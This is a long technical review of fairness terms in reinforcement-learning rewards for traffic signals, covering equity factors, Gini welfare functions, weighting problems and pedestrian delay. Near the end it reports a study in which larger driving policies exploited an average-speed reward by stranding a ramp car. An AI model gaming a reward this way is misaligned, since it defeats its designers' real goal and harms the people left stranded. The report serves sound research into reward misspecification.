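Yan and colleagues trained their controllers on demand from 0 to 6,000 vehicles an hour, at an intersection that began to saturate at around 3,000. The version with η = 0 did better in light traffic and the version with η = 1 in dense traffic. Judging by the lone-car bound, η = 1 may have done worse in light traffic partly because it can reward pointless delay. The version with η = 0.25 performed best over the whole range. The researchers trained each version three times.

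They then tested the η = 0.25 controller on 150 simulated hours of traffic. They compared it with max-pressure, a plan with equal green times, and Webster's method, which recalculates a fixed plan from recent traffic. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that got through before the hour ended.

| Vehicles per hour | Equal greens | Webster's method | Max-pressure | Learned, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
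| 500–1,500 | 97.38 | 97.47 | 97.59 | 97.76 |
| 1,500–2,500 | 97.09 | 97.52 | 97.54 | 97.95 |
| 2,500–3,500 | 93.77 | 95.34 | 95.91 | 97.76 |
| 3,500–4,500 | 87.16 | 86.65 | 88.84 | 92.88 |
| 4,500–5,500 | 77.62 | 74.90 | 81.75 | 86.27 |

Yan and colleagues tuned each competing controller separately for every test hour, which gave the competitors an advantage over the single learned controller that handled all 150 hours. Even so, at mid-range demand the learned controller's improvement could exceed 20 percent against max-pressure and 40 percent against the fixed-time plans. The gain was small at around 1,000 and 5,000 vehicles an hour. In light traffic many cars never have to queue, and when every lane has a queue, the best policy is close to giving each phase its turn.

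For a more realistic test, they trained a new controller for an intersection in Freiburg, Germany, and ran it on the traffic that road detectors counted there on 4 February 2020. Average travel time was nearly 30 percent lower than with the competing controllers, which they had tuned on the same day's traffic. But demand peaked at 1,740 vehicles an hour and every controller eventually cleared all the traffic, so the test did not include the lasting oversaturation in which the equity factor matters most.

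Both tests compare a complete design with controllers that do not learn. They show that a controller with an equity factor can be efficient. Neither test included the version with η = 0, so they do not show how much the factor itself adds to average travel time.

A year later, Yan, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the power function with a linear one. The reward for each released vehicle was 0.0027T + 0.946, where T is its travel time in seconds. This gives 1.00 after 20 seconds and 1.27 after 120. They found this form more intuitive, and it keeps rewards close to 1, which makes training easier to tune. It also removes the incentive to hold a lone car, because one more second of travel raises the reward by 0.0027, while their discount factor of 0.98 lowers it by at least 0.019.

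At intersections without signals, this controller told self-driving cars on the main road when to stop and let side-road traffic go. The experiment compared it with ordinary priority signs. At 1,000 to 2,000 vehicles an hour, with one car in ten under its control, the share of side-road vehicles that got through rose from 74.3 to 95.6 percent, and their median travel time fell by 61 percent. The self-driving cars on the main road took about 13 seconds longer on average, while the human drivers there lost almost no time.

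### Longest waits, relative delays and thresholds

Other designers changed which waits count in the reward. According to Riehl and colleagues, Li and colleagues developed a learning method in 2020 that aims at fairness rather than efficiency and measures it by the longest delay of any vehicle. If a driver is kept at a red light, that driver's delay eventually becomes the longest and raises the measure every second until the light turns green. Taken alone, however, the measure doesn't penalize a higher average delay. If one driver waits 60 seconds, the measure is the same whether fifty others wait 5 seconds or 59.

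*Joint Optimization of Traffic Signal Control and Vehicle Routing* (2023) uses a reward based on the total waiting time in each lane plus an adjustable coefficient times the wait of the first vehicle in the queue. The first vehicle has usually waited longest, so its wait approximates the lane's maximum, and the signal needs to track only one individual wait per lane. However, that wait is counted from when the vehicle last stopped, so a driver who just misses the green starts again from zero.

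*FairLight* (2023), which is unrelated to the constraint-based controller FAirLight, draws on an index of user satisfaction from transport research. Riehl and colleagues describe a measure of this type as the standard deviation of relative delay, which is each vehicle's delay divided by its travel time. A 60-second delay gives a relative delay of 0.5 in a two-minute trip and 0.1 in a ten-minute trip. This may match how annoyed drivers feel, but it gives someone on a long journey less protection from the same wait. *FairLight*'s controller picks a phase, then sets the length of the green. On standard traffic benchmarks, *FairLight* reports greater fairness, lower average travel time and faster learning than other learned signals.

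*FELight* (2024) applies the fairness penalty only when waiting exceeds a threshold. In light traffic, most drivers would stay below the threshold and the controller could concentrate on efficiency. This addresses the weakness of η = 1 but adds a second number to choose. *FELight* also trains on invented variations of recorded situations to get more out of limited traffic data. In tests on real traffic datasets, its signals were "relatively fairer" than those of leading methods, with no loss of performance.

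*Fair and Efficient Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller from City University of Hong Kong trained to reduce disparities between drivers' waiting times while maximising throughput. Including throughput guards against waits that are equal but long. In simulation, Wan and colleagues measured throughput, average wait, disparities between waits and Jain's fairness index, and found the signal both more equitable and more efficient.

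Two other designs balance fairness against throughput. *FIT* (2021) adapts proportional fair scheduling, a wireless-network rule that favours users who have received little service so far, to relieve lanes with few vehicles. In *Fairness-aware multi-agent reinforcement learning and visual perception for adaptive traffic signal control*, Fang, Zhao and Zhang (2024) combined throughput and fairness for several intersections at once. On a network from Jinan, China, and on artificial networks, their signals were fairer than leading alternatives and remained efficient.

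When the competing signals waste green time, a better policy can shorten both the long waits and the average, so a fairer controller need not increase average delay. These results suggest that fairness adds no delay on average, but they don't establish it, because the new controllers differ from their competitors in more than the reward. *FairLight* also varies the length of the green, *FELight* has its extra training data, and Fang and colleagues use a network designed to combine information from neighbouring intersections. Any of these could lower the average enough to hide an increase caused by the fairness term. Measuring the term's effect on average delay would require comparing two versions of one controller that differ only in that term.

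### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

Recent designs often use less direct measures of fairness than the square of each wait. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, from December 2025, penalises the variance of queue lengths. Its controller gives stop and go instructions to robot vehicles at intersections. In simulation, it greatly shortened the longest period of starvation without increasing average waits.

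Queue variance is a good indicator of neglect when the neglected road fills up, but it helps a lone driver much less. With twenty cars on the main road and one on the side road, serving the main road makes the queues more equal. The variance penalty is also the same whether the lone driver has waited ten seconds or ten minutes.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) rewards throughput and penalises queue length and total waiting time, with a separate weight for each. The waiting term is a plain total, so protection against starvation has to come from outside the reward. The phases follow a fixed order and no green lasts longer than 60 seconds, so every approach regularly gets a green light.

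A thesis from the University of Ghardaia in Algeria, *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Reinforcement Learning and Simulation* (2026), adds Jain's index to a reward for shorter delays, shorter queues and higher throughput. The other terms have to make up for the index's weaknesses.

Another recent proposal has more fairness in it than its formula suggests. Usaid, Silaych and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control*, start from the change in accumulated waiting:

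reward = −(W_next − W_now)

W is the total time that all vehicles now at the intersection have waited so far. While a driver waits, the controller loses one point per second. When the driver leaves after w seconds, W drops by w and the controller gets all w points back. Zhang and colleagues list an earlier signal that learned from a similar reward, the change in vehicle delay.

Without discounting, a completed wait would therefore carry no net penalty, however long it was. With discounting, the refund is worth less the later it comes. At γ = 0.99 per second, counted from the moment each driver stops, one 60-second wait carries a penalty of 12.5 points, while six 10-second waits carry 3.1 in total. For a wait of w seconds that is short compared with the discounting period, the penalty is close to (1 − γ)w(w + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the wait, as in the reward of Raeis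 and Leon-Garcia. The discount factor therefore implicitly affects fairness, and a designer who raises it to make the controller more far-sighted also weakens the protection against long waits.

Usaid and colleagues plan to add explicit fairness terms to this reward but have not yet trained the controller. They have tested only the part that counts vehicles in camera images, using 40 frames from an intersection in Jaipur, India. Its counts were off by an average of 3.3 vehicles in scenes with 12 to 49 vehicles. The maps it produces show where vehicles are but not how long each has been there, so the waiting times used in the reward would have to come from the simulator during training.

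Riehl and colleagues apply a similar trade-off to a signal that does not learn. When one phase is the most heavily used, their controller changes its green time in proportion to

αD − (1 − α)P

D measures how much more saturated this phase is than the other. P is e^N − 1, where N is the largest total wait on any road that currently has to stop. Because P grows exponentially, the choice of unit for N is critical. If N is in seconds, five vehicle-seconds of waiting already give P a value of 147, while D is normally below 1, so almost any α would give the same result. Waiting time on the stopped roads can keep the formula from lengthening the busy phase's green, but this rule alone cannot make the green shorter than before.

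### How demand changes the meaning of the setting

Nearly all these designs leave the designer to choose one number (α, β, η or a threshold), and its effect depends on how much traffic there is. In the reward of Raeis and Leon-Garcia, the squared term in a vehicle's penalty is αw times as large as the linear term, where w is the waiting time in seconds. With α = 0.02, the squared term is a fifth as large when drivers wait 10 seconds and four times as large when they wait 200. The same setting can therefore barely affect the signal at night but dominate its decisions at rush hour.

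Some of this shift is useful, since long waits matter most in heavy traffic. But when demand stays above capacity, every wait grows, and a penalty on long waits no longer falls mainly on a few neglected drivers. A threshold has the same problem once almost every driver has waited past it. The reward still penalizes longer waits more, but each change of phase now delays a long queue whose drivers also incur large penalties.

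Yan and colleagues found that a compromise value, η = 0.25, did better across the range of demand than either 0 or 1, so a designer need not retrain the signal for every hour of the day. But they compared only these three values, at one simulated intersection. Their bounds also depend on the discount factor, the saturation flow and the seconds lost at each phase change, so 0.25 may not suit an intersection with a longer yellow or slower traffic.

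None of these numbers corresponds to a longest acceptable wait either. A designer who wants nobody to wait more than 60 seconds cannot calculate the right α from that limit, and instead has to train controllers with several values and check the resulting waits, then repeat the search if demand changes.

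## Rewards that favour the worst-served road

All the rewards so far reduce the traffic to one number before the controller learns from it. Another approach keeps a separate score for each road into the intersection, such as the negative of the waiting time there. Where two streets cross, the reward is a list of four numbers, and so is the return. To compare two policies, the designer combines the four returns with a welfare function, a formula from economics that rates how well off a whole group is.

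### The generalised Gini function

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalised Gini function. It sorts the roads from worst to best served and gives the worst-served road the largest weight:

GGF = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_N v_N

Here v₁ is the score of the worst-served road, v₂ that of the next worst, and so on. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and get smaller from w₁ to w_N. If the scores are waiting times, the longest wait gets the largest weight and a lower total is better.

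Suppose the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each divided by 15, and a designer compares two signal plans.

| | Uneven plan | Even plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait on each road | 10, 10, 20, 80 s | 30, 30, 35, 35 s |
| Plain average | 30 s | 32.5 s |
| Calculation | (8×80 + 4×20 + 2×10 + 1×10)/15 | (8×35 + 4×35 + 2×30 + 1×30)/15 |
| Welfare score | 50 s | 34 s |

The uneven plan has the better plain average, but the even plan scores better on the welfare function. The uneven plan scores 50, the same as four roads with a mean wait of 50 seconds each. With these weights, the designer would therefore accept a mean wait of 49 seconds on every road to remove the 80-second wait, although the average would rise from 30 to 49 seconds.

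The function is named after the Gini coefficient. With weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, the score equals the mean wait multiplied by one plus the Gini coefficient. For the uneven plan, that is 30 × 1.458, or about 44 seconds.

### Three principles, and two other welfare functions

The function satisfies three principles that Siddique, Weng and Zimmer require of a fair solution:

- Impartiality means treating equals equally. If two roads swap their waits, the score stays the same.
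- Equity means preferring a transfer from a better-served road to a worse-served one, as long as it does not reverse their order. Moving 10 seconds of waiting from the 80-second road to the 20-second road lowers the score from 50 to 47.3.
- Efficiency, which Jain's index can violate, means preferring any change that shortens one road's wait and lengthens nobody else's.

Putting all the weight on the worst-served road gives the max-min rule, which makes the worst outcome as good as possible. Weng (2019) points out that this rule fails the equity and efficiency principles. Like a reward based only on the longest delay, it leaves out the other waits.

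A common fix is to break ties by comparing the second-worst road, then the third. This rule would still choose 79 seconds on every road over the uneven plan, because doing so saves one second on the worst road. The generalised Gini function covers the range from max-min to the plain average, which it gives when all the weights are equal.

*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) lists α-fairness as an alternative. It adds up u^(1−α)/(1−α) over the roads, or the logarithm of u when α = 1, where u measures how well each road is served. Because u must be positive, vehicles served per minute is a better measure than negative waiting time. With α = 0 the function is the plain total, and as α grows it approaches max-min. With α = 1, raising a side road from 1 car a minute to 2 is worth as much as raising the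 main road from 10 to 20.

### Why learning gets harder

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the return being a sum, which lets the program learn from each reward as it arrives. The generalised Gini function isn't linear, because the weights depend on the final ranking of the roads. Applying it every second and adding up the results therefore gives a different answer from applying it to each road's total.

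In a two-road example, the score is a weighted sum of waiting times, with a weight of 2/3 on the road that waits longer and 1/3 on the other, so lower is better. Each minute of red adds 60 seconds of waiting. Over two minutes, a signal that alternates makes each road wait 60 seconds and scores 60. A signal that keeps one road green throughout makes the other wait 120 seconds and scores 80. But if the designer scores each minute separately, one road waits 60 seconds and the other 0 in every minute. Each minute then scores 40 and both signals total 80, so the reward no longer favours alternating over starving one road.

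The best action can therefore depend on what has already happened. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two users and one point left to hand out. The point should go to the second user if their totals so far are 10 and 2, but to the first if the totals are 2 and 10, even though nothing else differs. Adding the running totals to the state lets the policy choose differently in the two cases.

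Another difficulty is that scoring each road's average wait can rank plans differently from scoring each morning and averaging the scores. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides which of the two roads waits 60 seconds and which waits 0. Each road averages 30 seconds, so the averages score 30, but each morning scores 40. A steady plan in which both roads always wait 35 seconds scores 35 by either method, so it beats the coin toss only when each morning is scored separately.

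Siddique, Li and colleagues argue for scoring average outcomes, because averaging the scores of individual outcomes cannot guarantee fair treatment between users. Scoring averages makes sense for commuters who use the same road every day, since their good and bad mornings even out. But a signal could give a road too little green time on one day and make up for it on another, and someone who drove through only on the bad day would not be compensated.

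A policy that chooses at random may do better than any fixed rule when the goal is fair average outcomes. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a case with a single state and three actions. The first action gives two users 3 and 0 points, the second gives them 0 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. The best fixed choice for the worse-off user is the third action, which gives 1 point per step. Tossing a coin between the first two actions gives each user 1.5 on average.

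Taking turns would achieve the same result without randomness, but it requires memory. A signal whose state includes the time since each phase last had green already has some memory, so it may need randomness less than this example suggests.

With discounting, the best policy can also depend on where the program starts. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer give a small example where the best plan from one state includes an action that no longer looks best from the next state. Standard methods assume that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal, and this example breaks that assumption. The problem disappears if the designer scores the long-run average reward instead, and they prove that a policy trained with discounting comes close to this goal when γ is near 1.

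### Adapting the learning algorithms

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer adapted three standard algorithms. One is DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate the return that follows each action. The fair version estimates a return for each action and each road, so a signal with four phases and four roads needs 16 numbers. It then works as follows:

1. For each phase, add the rewards just received to the discounted estimates of what each road will receive later.
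2. Combine the four results with the generalised Gini function, and select the phase with the best score.
3. Update each road's estimate separately, using the selected phase.

Each road's return is still a plain sum, so the usual update can be applied to each road separately, and the welfare function is used only to choose the phase. But this method scores the fairness of each possible outcome before averaging, so it improves average fairness, which is only a lower bound on the fairness of the average outcome. It also learns a fixed rule rather than a randomised one.

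The other two algorithms, A2C and PPO, adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. For each road, the program estimates which change in the policy would improve that road's return. It then combines these changes using the ranked weights, giving the largest weight to whichever road has the worst expected return at that point in training. This method optimises the fairness of average outcomes and can learn randomised policies.

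### Results at one intersection

Weng tested a fair version of DQN in SUMO at an intersection with eight lanes, treating each lane as a separate user. Over 20 runs, the average wait was 420.72 simulator steps with ordinary DQN and 427.05 with the fair version, an increase of 1.5 percent. The fair version spread the waits more evenly across the lanes. Both controllers use the same learning method and differ mainly in the welfare function, which is close to the comparison that most tests of fair rewards lack.

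Siddique, Weng and Zimmer then ran a larger experiment at an intersection of four roads with two lanes each, under heavy traffic. The signal chose among four phases, with ten seconds of green and four of yellow when the phase changed. The weights were in the ratio 8:4:2:1, and the results are averages over 50 runs. Each of the three fair algorithms had a longer average wait than its ordinary version, but a better welfare score and a lower coefficient of variation between roads. All three still had shorter average waits than a fixed cycle with optimised timing.

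Fair PPO achieved the best welfare score. The authors suggest that randomised policies may help in traffic because the signal has only partial information. They also trained PPO with γ = 0.99999 instead of 0.99 and found very similar scores, so discounting seems to have mattered little here.

Park and colleagues' method for the max-min rule alternates between training the signal on a weighted sum of the roads' rewards and adjusting the weights. Each adjustment moves the weights towards those for which the best policy's weighted return is lowest, which puts more weight on roads that are hard to serve well. The method also rewards some randomness in the policy.

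In their SUMO test, more traffic came from the north and south than from the east and west. The table shows the return for the worst-served road; values nearer zero are better.

| Controller | Return of the worst-served road |
|---|---|
| Trained on the plain average | −2,397 |
| DQN adapted to average the max-min score | −1,837 |
| Park and colleagues' method | −1,455 |

The standard deviation of the four roads' returns was 174.8 with the learned-weight method and 937.2 with the plain average. Keeping the weights equal and leaving everything else unchanged widened the gap between the busy and quiet roads again. Learning the weights therefore explains much of the improvement.

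However, in this experiment and the one by Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, each road's score is the total waiting time of all its cars, not the mean. If forty cars on the main road have each waited 10 seconds, their total is 400 seconds, so the main road counts as worse served than a side road where one car has waited 300 seconds. In the test by Park and colleagues, the learned weights were 0.43 and 0.30 for the busy north and south roads, and 0.15 and 0.12 for the east and west roads.

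The function can thus spread waiting evenly between roads and still leave a driver on a quiet road with a long wait. Using the mean wait, as in the example of the two plans, would give the lone driver's road the largest weight. But one second of waiting for that driver would then count for more than one second for all forty drivers combined.

### Several intersections

When each intersection has its own controller, the designer can apply the welfare function to intersections instead of roads. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Fair Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Control*, report that standard methods often treat intersections unfairly. They adapted three methods so that each controller estimates its local return while contributing to the generalised Gini score of the whole network. In six simulated traffic environments, the adapted methods were more efficient than existing ones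 and treated intersections more equally.

At a single intersection, by contrast, fairness slightly lengthened the average wait. The results may differ because separately trained controllers coordinate poorly, which leaves room to improve both fairness and the average wait. Fairness between intersections also doesn't ensure fairness within them, because an intersection can have a good total score while traffic on one of its side roads waits a very long time.

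### Adjusting a trained controller

A city might want a fairer signal without training it again. Siddique, Li and colleagues leave the original policy unchanged and train a second network, using recorded runs with some random actions added. This network estimates how much each action will improve welfare, given the state and the running totals. When the controller is in use, it multiplies the original probability of each action by

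e^(λ × welfare estimate)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The designer chooses λ, and λ = 0 leaves the policy as it was. Suppose a signal picks the main road with probability 0.8 and the side road with probability 0.2, and the rescaled welfare estimates are −1 and +1. With λ = 1, the probability of serving the side road rises to 0.65.

The method has less effect when the original policy almost never serves the side road. If the probability of serving it is 0.001, the same adjustment raises it only to about 0.007. A phase with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, so the method can't help a road that the policy has learned never to serve.

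The authors did not test it on traffic signals. In a simulation of two endangered species, the adjusted policies achieved the most equal populations and the largest minimum population. The other two tests, collecting objects in a maze and harvesting four crops, were less encouraging for the worst-served objective. The table shows the results for PPO.

| Test and version | Total reward | Reward of the worst-served objective |
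|---|---|---|
| Maze: original | 290 | 0.03 |
| Maze: adjusted afterwards | 296 | 0.22 |
| Maze: trained for welfare | 280 | 57.05 |
| Crops: original | 700 | 0.01 |
| Crops: adjusted afterwards | 804 | 0.03 |
| Crops: trained for welfare | 483 | 52.12 |

The adjustment raised the total and reduced the coefficient of variation, but the worst-served objective stayed near zero. At an intersection, this would mean that the worst-served road still got almost no service. Training for welfare from the start did not always help either. With A2C and DQN, the worst-served crop also stayed near zero.

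The theory also has a gap. The stated aim is fair average outcomes, but the proof shows that the method's training goal is equivalent to average fairness. Traffic outcomes vary by chance, and the two goals agree only when outcomes don't.

### What the designer still chooses

The designer still has to decide how steeply the weights fall. If each weight is 1.2 times the next instead of twice the next, the even plan still scores better than the uneven one. But an even plan could then have at most 35 seconds on every road before the uneven plan scored better, compared with 50 seconds under the steeper weights.

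Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network on many sets of weights. The user still has to choose a set, but can do so after training, when it is easier to see what each one does.

Ranked weights are easier to defend against the charge of arbitrariness than fixed weights, because they express a principle rather than a preference for a particular road. The weight of 8 goes to whichever road is worst served, so if the traffic on two roads changes places, their weights do too. A designer can defend "help the worst served first" to residents without knowing which road that will be, but would need a reason specific to the northern road to justify giving it a fixed weight of 8.

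The designer can also depart from this principle on purpose. *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) extends the method to cases where some users are entitled to preferential treatment, as buses might be. The designer still has to decide which users deserve it.

A large weight on the worst-served road doesn't limit how long its drivers wait. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, a change that saves one second there but adds nine seconds on the best-served road lowers the reward. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a single welfare score doesn't show who is badly served or guarantee anyone near-equal treatment. They propose a constraint on inequality instead.

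In one test, four programs had to share a server. A learner trained with the generalised Gini function kept the server busy 99 percent of the time, but the best-served program received a utility of 0.98 and the worst-served received nothing. An equal split would have scored much higher on this function, so the learner had failed to maximise its own objective. Adding the constraint to this learner reduced the best-served program's utility to 0.85, but the worst-served program still received nothing on average.

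## Why several aims are hard to combine in one weighted reward

In the server test, the learner failed to maximise its own welfare score, but a weighted reward can go wrong even when training succeeds. This is because the designer has to decide beforehand how many seconds on one road are worth one second on another, and some sensible compromises can't be reached with any such number.

### A compromise that no weights select

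Suppose a signal can follow one of three policies, P, Q or R. The table shows the mean wait on each road and the weighted total for three pairs of weights, with the main road's weight first. Lower totals are better.

| Policy | Main road | Side road | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 7 and 4 | Weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 s | 90 s | 100 | 430 | 110 |
| Q | 30 s | 60 s | 90 | 450 | 120 |
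| R | 50 s | 20 s | 70 | 430 | 120 |

No policy is worse than another on both roads. No pair of positive weights selects Q, even though it would suit a designer who thinks 90 seconds is too long for the side road but doesn't want to hold traffic on a busy main road for 50.

To see why, let r be the main road's weight divided by the side road's. Q has a lower total than P only if

30r + 60 < 10r + 90, which means r < 1.5

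and a lower total than R only if

30r + 60 < 50r + 20, which means r > 2

No value of r meets both conditions. With weights of 7 and 4, r is 1.75 and P and R tie at 430, but Q is still worse, at 450.

The midpoint between P and R has waits of 30 and 55 seconds, which are better than Q's. Its weighted total is the average of the totals for P and R, so at least one of those two policies always beats Q. If Q's side-road wait were 50 seconds instead of 60, Q would be the best policy for any r between 1.5 and 2.

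A signal could alternate daily between P and R, which would put its averages at the midpoint between theirs. Those averages would be better than Q's, but side-road drivers would still wait 90 seconds every other day.

The ranked weights of the generalised Gini function don't select Q either, because R has both the lower maximum (50 seconds against 60) and the lower minimum (20 against 30). A penalty on squared waits can select Q. If the main road carries four cars for every car on the side road, and each car waits its road's mean, the squared waits add up to 8,500 for P, 7,200 for Q and 10,400 for R. Q has the lowest total as long as the main road carries between 2 and about 5.6 times as many cars as the side road.

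A small change in the weights can also have a large effect. In the example, raising r from 1.7 to 1.8 switches the best policy from R to P and increases the side road's wait from 20 to 90 seconds. Wei and colleagues warn that minor differences in the weights can produce dramatically different results, even though the usual terms all correlate with travel time. They add that transportation theory does not guarantee that maximising a weighted sum of these terms gives the best travel times.

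### Different units and ranges

A weight also has to convert between units. Twenty cars that have each waited 30 seconds make a queue of 20 vehicles and a total wait of 600 seconds. If a reward subtracts both with equal weights, waiting time makes up 97 percent of the penalty.

A reward term's influence depends on how much it changes from one action to another, so even a large term has little influence if it stays the same whatever the signal does. A designer can't tell from the weights how much each term changes. For example, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* gives robot vehicles a reward with a weight of 1 on clearing the vehicle's own queue, 0.5 on a measure of collision risk and 0.2 on the variance of queue lengths, which is the fairness term.

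If the normalised queues range from 0 to 1, their variance can't exceed 0.25, so the fairness penalty, which has a weight of 0.2, can't exceed 0.05. When one of the eight approaches is full and the others are empty, the penalty is only 0.022, while the collision-risk penalty can reach 0.5. Fairness therefore has much less influence at any one moment than one might expect from its weight, although small penalties can add up over time.

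In *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) encountered the problem of units when they compared 30 rewards for a signal serving vehicles and pedestrians. They simulated a real junction in Greater Manchester, England. Each reward had a vehicle part and a pedestrian part, with weights adding up to 1.

Equal weights for vehicles and pedestrians were enough when rewards were based on queues, or on vehicle speed as a share of the maximum. Rewards based on waiting time, delay or throughput needed tuning by hand, with 80 or 95 percent of the weight on pedestrians. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton call this tuning undesirable because reinforcement learning is supposed to spare engineers that work. The speed-based rewards also gave the shortest waits for both vehicles and pedestrians, followed closely by the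 queue-based rewards.

### Counting the same delay twice

Many traffic measures overlap. For example, a reward that penalises both the queue and the waiting added each second counts the same delay twice. With ten cars waiting, each term subtracts 10 points a second. If the designer adds a fairness term and weights all three terms equally, delay gets two-thirds of the weight and fairness gets one-third.

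How much the reward terms overlap depends on the traffic, so lowering their weights by a fixed amount can't correct for the overlap in all conditions. When a signal clears a queue, throughput rises and the queue shrinks, so the two measures carry much the same information. But in oversaturation, throughput stays at its maximum while the queue keeps growing.

Throughput can improve while waiting times get worse. In the mixed-traffic study, one version of the controller also rerouted robot vehicles. When robots made up 40 percent of traffic, rerouting raised throughput per intersection by 9 percent, but it also raised the average wait from 5.69 to 5.85 seconds. A designer who added throughput to the reward as a second measure of waiting would have both rewarded and penalised this change.

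### Weights that depend on demand

Suppose a reward subtracts 1 point for each second a car waits and 5 points for each second a pedestrian waits. Four waiting pedestrians then count as much as 20 cars. If a walk phase would hold up 15 cars, the pedestrians get it. At rush hour it might hold up 40, and the same four people keep waiting even though the weight is unchanged. The equity factor of Yan and colleagues depends on demand in a similar way.

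In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, an earlier study without pedestrians, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice of reward matters at three levels of demand, the highest slightly more than the junction could serve. They trained a signal ten times with each reward, kept the best version and tested it in 100 simulated runs at each level. The table shows the average wait per vehicle for six of the rewards.

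| Reward | 1,714 vehicles/h | 2,117 vehicles/h | 2,400 vehicles/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, multiplied by demand | 6.13 s | 8.22 s | 14.33 s |
| Average speed | 6.24 s | 8.61 s | 14.95 s |
| Square of the total queue | 6.35 s | 8.56 s | 16.22 s |
| Waiting time, divided by demand | 6.70 s | 9.60 s | 17.68 s |
| Waiting time | 6.64 s | 11.88 s | 26.27 s |
| Change in waiting time | 7.15 s | 16.59 s | 29.21 s |

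Waiting times under these six rewards differ by about a second at the lowest demand, so a designer who compared them only in light traffic would find little reason to prefer one. At the highest demand, the worst reward leads to twice as much waiting as the best. The worst reward uses the change in accumulated waiting, the same form as the reward that Usaid and colleagues propose.

Dividing the waiting time by demand cut the average wait in the heaviest traffic by a third. If demand is constant, this division does not change which policy has the highest return, since it scales every reward by the same factor. The improvement therefore probably comes from the training, in which one network had to learn from both light and heavy traffic. The scale of a reward can affect the result even when it does not change the aim.

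### Many small delays against a few long ones

*Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?* (Levinson, 2026) measured how much short delays to many people outweigh long delays to a few at 168 intersections in Sydney. The average pedestrian delay was 39.8 seconds per crossing if everyone waits for the walk signal, or 29.8 seconds if some people cross early, as observers had seen. The average vehicle waited 10.4 seconds.

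The pedestrian figures come from the method that estimates arrivals from the first press of the button. Levinson (2026), in *Estimating Pedestrian Flows and Signal Delay from Sydney Traffic-Signal Event Histories*, applied it to signal records from 18 September 2018 and estimated 331,729 crossings at 174 intersections. The estimates depend on how the method is calibrated, but under each of 38 calibrations pedestrians waited between 2.7 and 4.8 times as long as vehicles. Pedestrians seem to wait longer at quiet intersections than at busy ones, because the mean wait rises from 39.8 to 49 seconds when every intersection counts equally instead of every crossing.

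Vehicles still account for most of the total delay because they pass through intersections about 14 times as often as pedestrians cross, according to *Measuring Pedestrian Delay in Sydney from Signal Data* (Levinson, 2026). The average intersection therefore accumulates 79 vehicle-hours of delay and only 22 pedestrian-hours, even though each pedestrian waits almost four times as long.

Levinson then modelled a timing change that favours pedestrians. It brings the walk signal forward to within 30 seconds of the first button press, if the phase before it has reached its minimum length. The model assumes that the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians stay the same. Across 95 intersections, the change saves 440 pedestrian-hours and adds 886 vehicle-hours.

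At an average of 1.2 people per vehicle, the added delay is about 1,063 person-hours. The change is therefore worthwhile only if an hour of pedestrian waiting counts more than 2.42 times as much as an hour of delay for someone in a vehicle (1,063/440). In a seven-day experiment at 35 intersections, the threshold was 2.22. If the change had to be made everywhere or nowhere, it would lower a reward that counts everyone equally, like the one tested in Melbourne.

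At 29 of the 95 intersections, pedestrians and vehicles both save time, because an earlier walk signal can also bring an earlier green for some vehicles. Any positive weights would favour the change there. At the other 66, the change adds more than 886 vehicle-hours in total and saves fewer than 440 pedestrian-hours, so their combined threshold must be higher than 2.42. A city that used the overall figure everywhere would accept a worse exchange at those 66 than it realised.

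These numbers are also based on the assumption that everyone waits for the walk signal. People who already cross early have less time to gain, so accounting for them would probably raise the threshold.

### When the average improves and one driver is stuck

A more extreme example comes from a program that drives cars instead of setting signals. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway with an entry ramp in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The real aim was short journeys without hard acceleration, but one test replaced journey time in the reward with the average speed of all cars.

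Programs with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Programs with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because the highway carried far more cars than the ramp, but the average journey time rose sharply.

Suppose the reward is the average speed of all cars, and ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all eleven travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other ten travel at 30 and the average is 27.3, so the reward is higher even though the car on the ramp never arrives.

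Average speed also did best of the rewards in both Manchester studies. But those studies compared average waiting times, which may hardly rise when a signal leaves one car stuck. Their results are a good reason to use speed to reduce the average wait, but weaker evidence that it treats everyone acceptably.

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four settings, including a game, insulin dosing and rules for a simulated epidemic. Four of the rewards measured the right things with the wrong weights. Only one of these four, which penalised lane changes too little, led to worse results on the real objective as the networks grew. The other five used a wrong measure or measured only part of the road, and four of them led to worse results.

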